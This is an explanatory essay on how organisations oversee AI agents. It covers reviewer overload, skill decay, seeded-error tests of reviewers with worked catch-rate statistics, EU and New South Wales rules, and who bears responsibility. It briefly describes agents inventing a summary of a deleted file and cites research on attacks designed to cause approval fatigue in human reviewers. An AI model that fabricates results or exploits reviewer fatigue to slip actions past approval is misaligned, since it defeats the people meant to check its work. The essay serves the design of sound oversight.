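Output targets can also give an independent reviewer a reason to approve requests. If the company judges Tom by how many pull requests he clears, he does worse each time he reads one carefully. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and rewarding good oversight instead. Rewarding rejections would encourage him to reject harmless requests. It is safer to set aside hours in his week for reviewing and judge the quality of a sample of his decisions. The reasoning is simple enough to act on, although there seems to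 be little direct evidence on how dropping targets affects agents' work.

### Regular work without AI

A case in *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer published in July by the research institute Data & Society, shows why reviewers need to know the work itself. During fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the result passed the laboratory's test. The team discovered the mistake only when it examined the agent's steps. Someone who had never analysed such data might not have noticed it even then.

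Evidence that people lose such skills has begun to appear in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which doctors look for bowel growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without its help afterwards. The study compared two periods, so differences between the patients or busier days might explain part of the fall. If AI was the cause, an occasional morning without it may not be enough to maintain skills, because these doctors were still doing some of their examinations unaided.

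Some skills fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Reviewing an agent's work consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

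Ruth could therefore read one contract in ten before she sees anything an agent has written about it. She would practise the skill, and she could compare her notes with the agent's to see what each had missed. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar exercise for teams that supervise several agents. Reviewers take a completed job and reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The company records how accurate they are, how long they take and which handovers between agents they miss. Both exercises take time away from reviews, so the company has to include them when it calculates reviewer capacity.

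### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Airports test baggage screeners with a method called threat image projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of real bags, software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to one of them. The screener has to flag the bag as if the object were real. The software then reveals that it was a test and records whether the screener caught the object. Screeners get regular practice with objects they almost never see in real bags, and the airport learns how often screeners miss them.

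Seeded errors, such as the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers, do the same for people who review agents. A company that tries this must ensure the software blocks the seeded action even if the reviewer approves it, or the test could delete real drawings.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. An airport avoids this by telling the screener at once when an object was a test. Tolland Pumps should likewise tell Tom at once when the company planted a mistake, so that he doesn't blame his agents for it.

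Suppose the company puts 50 seeded errors among Tom's requests over a month and he catches 40. His estimated catch rate is 40/50, or 80%. The margin of error for a 95% range is about:

1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / number of seeded errors)

Tom's margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 11 percentage points. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated this way would include his true rate.

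| Seeded errors | Caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 62% to 98% |
| 50 | 40 | 80% | 69% to 91% |
| 200 | 160 | 80% | 74% to 86% |

Quadrupling the number of seeded errors halves the margin of error but takes four times as much of Tom's time. At four minutes each and £60 an hour, 50 seeded errors cost £200 to review and 200 cost £800. The formula doesn't work when a reviewer catches every seeded error, because it gives a margin of zero. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of seeded errors, which is 15% for someone who caught all 20.

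The catch rate also helps estimate how many real errors get through. If Tom found 12 real errors in the same month, there were probably about 12/0.8 = 15 in total, so he missed about three. With a catch rate anywhere from 69% to 91%, he could have missed between one and five.

The company could compare a reviewer's busy days with his quiet ones to find out whether overload affects him. Say he caught 23 of 25 seeded errors on quiet days and 17 of 25 on busy days. The difference is 24 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 45 points, and even that is rough with such small numbers. The company would have good reason to reduce his load on busy days while it collects more data, but it should not yet claim to have measured the effect.

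All these estimates assume that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Obvious seeded errors make reviewers look better than they are. Reusing agents' past mistakes helps, but only mistakes that somebody noticed can be reused. Seeding also makes errors more common. The research on rare targets suggests that people then find a larger share of them, so Tom's 80% may be higher than his rate in a month without tests. That improvement is useful, but it probably lasts only while the tests continue.

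Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors canaries, and propose that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or get more training. They would also test the agents, for example by asking one to summarise a deleted file. An agent fails if it invents a summary. Reviewers can then give more attention to work from the agents that fail.

### When measuring reviewers becomes surveillance

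Seeded errors and records of how long people spend on each request are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A company may introduce them to protect reviewers from overload and later use them to decide on bonuses or dismissals. Reviewers would then have a reason to leave requests open while doing something else, so that they appear to be reading, and the company could no longer tell from the data who is overloaded.

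Small samples also make such uses unfair. Suppose five reviewers each have a true catch rate of 80% and each receive ten seeded errors. There is a 47% chance that at least one will catch six or fewer through bad luck alone. A manager who ranked the five would mistake this person for the weakest reviewer.

Tolland Pumps can learn most of what it needs without individual scores. To find out whether it sends its reviewers too many requests, it can combine the results of all five and compare busy weeks with quiet ones. It can show each reviewer's results only to that reviewer, and agree with staff in advance not to use them for pay or discipline. The drawback is that it might not notice a reviewer who needs help.

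### What the rules require

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk AI systems between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

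Neither article mentions workload or limits how many decisions one person may oversee. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, and that approving forty requests unread is not effective oversight. But that is an interpretation, and a company could appoint a trained person with full authority and still send them far too much work. Both articles also apply only to high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Ines's programming agents would normally fall outside them. Software that assesses reviewers might be covered, because the Act lists AI systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as high-risk.

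The Act, which became law in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, including those in these two articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should check the current date for its kind of system before making plans.

Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, is more specific than the EU's law about which decisions should reach a person. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list its four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. Such triggers can reduce the number of approval requests, but they don't guarantee that a reviewer can handle the rest.

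The list appears in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a separate document on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents accepts that people can't approve every action in long and complex tasks. It says developers should build ways for people to intervene, and organisations that use agents should choose oversight that fits the risk. Agents would get more freedom as they prove reliable, which is sensible as long as someone has checked the results. The report describes approval fatigue as a weakness and cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause it. But its principle on human oversight doesn't limit anyone's workload, whereas Reid and colleagues recommend a budget for each reviewer.

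New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, has a law that directly covers workload. The *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Employers must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that work allocated by such a system doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. They must also consider whether it leads to excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or surveillance. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, but *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, includes the same wording on workload.

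The eleven contract questions that an agent sent to Ruth look like work allocated by a digital system, so a similar case in Sydney could fall under this duty. Permission prompts are harder to classify, since Ines started the agents herself. Mallesons considers the definition's scope unclear. According to L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, legislators removed the word "software" from the definition because of concerns that it might cover ordinary email and messaging tools. It is therefore debatable whether the definition covers an agent that sends its questions by email.

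The law also differs from the EU's in what it protects, which is workers' health and safety. An approval gate is there to prevent harm from the agent's actions. If Ines clicks through her prompts without feeling any strain, her employer may have met its duty to her even though nobody is checking what the agents delete. Because the law also covers excessive metrics and surveillance, it would limit how closely the company could monitor her to find this out.

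New South Wales's work health and safety minister, Sophie Cotsis, said that if an employer delegates tasks to an algorithm that causes harm, "managers are responsible for the human impact", as OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026* reports. The Act received assent in February 2026, but SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains that its main provisions will start at least one month after the regulator publishes guidelines on inspections. Union officials with a permit will then be able to require an employer to help them inspect a system that they suspect breaches the law.

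Other Australian states may follow. In *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), the ACTU, the country's trade union federation, welcomes an October review that proposed new protections from AI and workplace surveillance.

### Who should answer for the load

Companies that sell agents often give the user final responsibility. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company acknowledged new risks but assured users that "you're always in control". OpenAI said the agent would ask permission before consequential actions, and that users could interrupt it or take over at any time.

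Passi and Singh argue that this makes users responsible for failures they can't prevent. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and a person near an automated system can similarly absorb the blame. Passi and Singh say that people need to understand what the agent can do, see what it is doing and be able to direct it before they can usefully intervene. Developers have concentrated on ways to intervene, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of an agent's work.

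One of their examples shows how much a user may have to read. Researchers asked a system of five agents which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to produce an answer of two city names. Reading those messages at 250 words a minute would take 29 minutes.

Vendors have good reasons to leave decisions with the user. OpenAI can't know which of Tolland Pumps' folders are safe to delete. People also want to be able to stop software that acts in their name, and Anthropic's argument for letting users intervene when it matters depends on their being able to do so. Passi and Singh agree that users are necessary, but they object to making them responsible for supervising systems that nobody designed to be supervised.

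They argue persuasively that oversight is difficult. Their argument about blame is less complete, because the fieldwork concerns scientists testing agents, not employees whose manager held them responsible for a failure. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the agreement between the two publications is not independent confirmation.

Passi and Singh would divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and those that use them. Builders should let users trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it. Employers should provide time, training and staff for oversight, and specify who may halt an agent or withdraw its access. They should treat reviewing as part of someone's job instead of adding it to a full workload.

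A company also has to know whose agent caused the load before it can hold anyone responsible. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a permanent identity linked to a named owner, and not letting several agents share one account. The person at Anthropic who kept receiving T-shirt requests from agents could then have contacted the agents' owners.

At Tolland Pumps, the vendor would be responsible for making the approval prompt show what a script deletes. The sales manager, who owns the contract agent, would be responsible for how many questions it sends and whether the urgent label is justified. Ruth's manager would decide how many hours a week she spends on agents' questions, and could pause the agent when the questions take more time than that. Ruth would still be responsible for her judgement of each clause she reads. If she runs out of time, she should be able to leave the remaining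 questions unanswered and tell her manager, without being penalised for the length of her queue.
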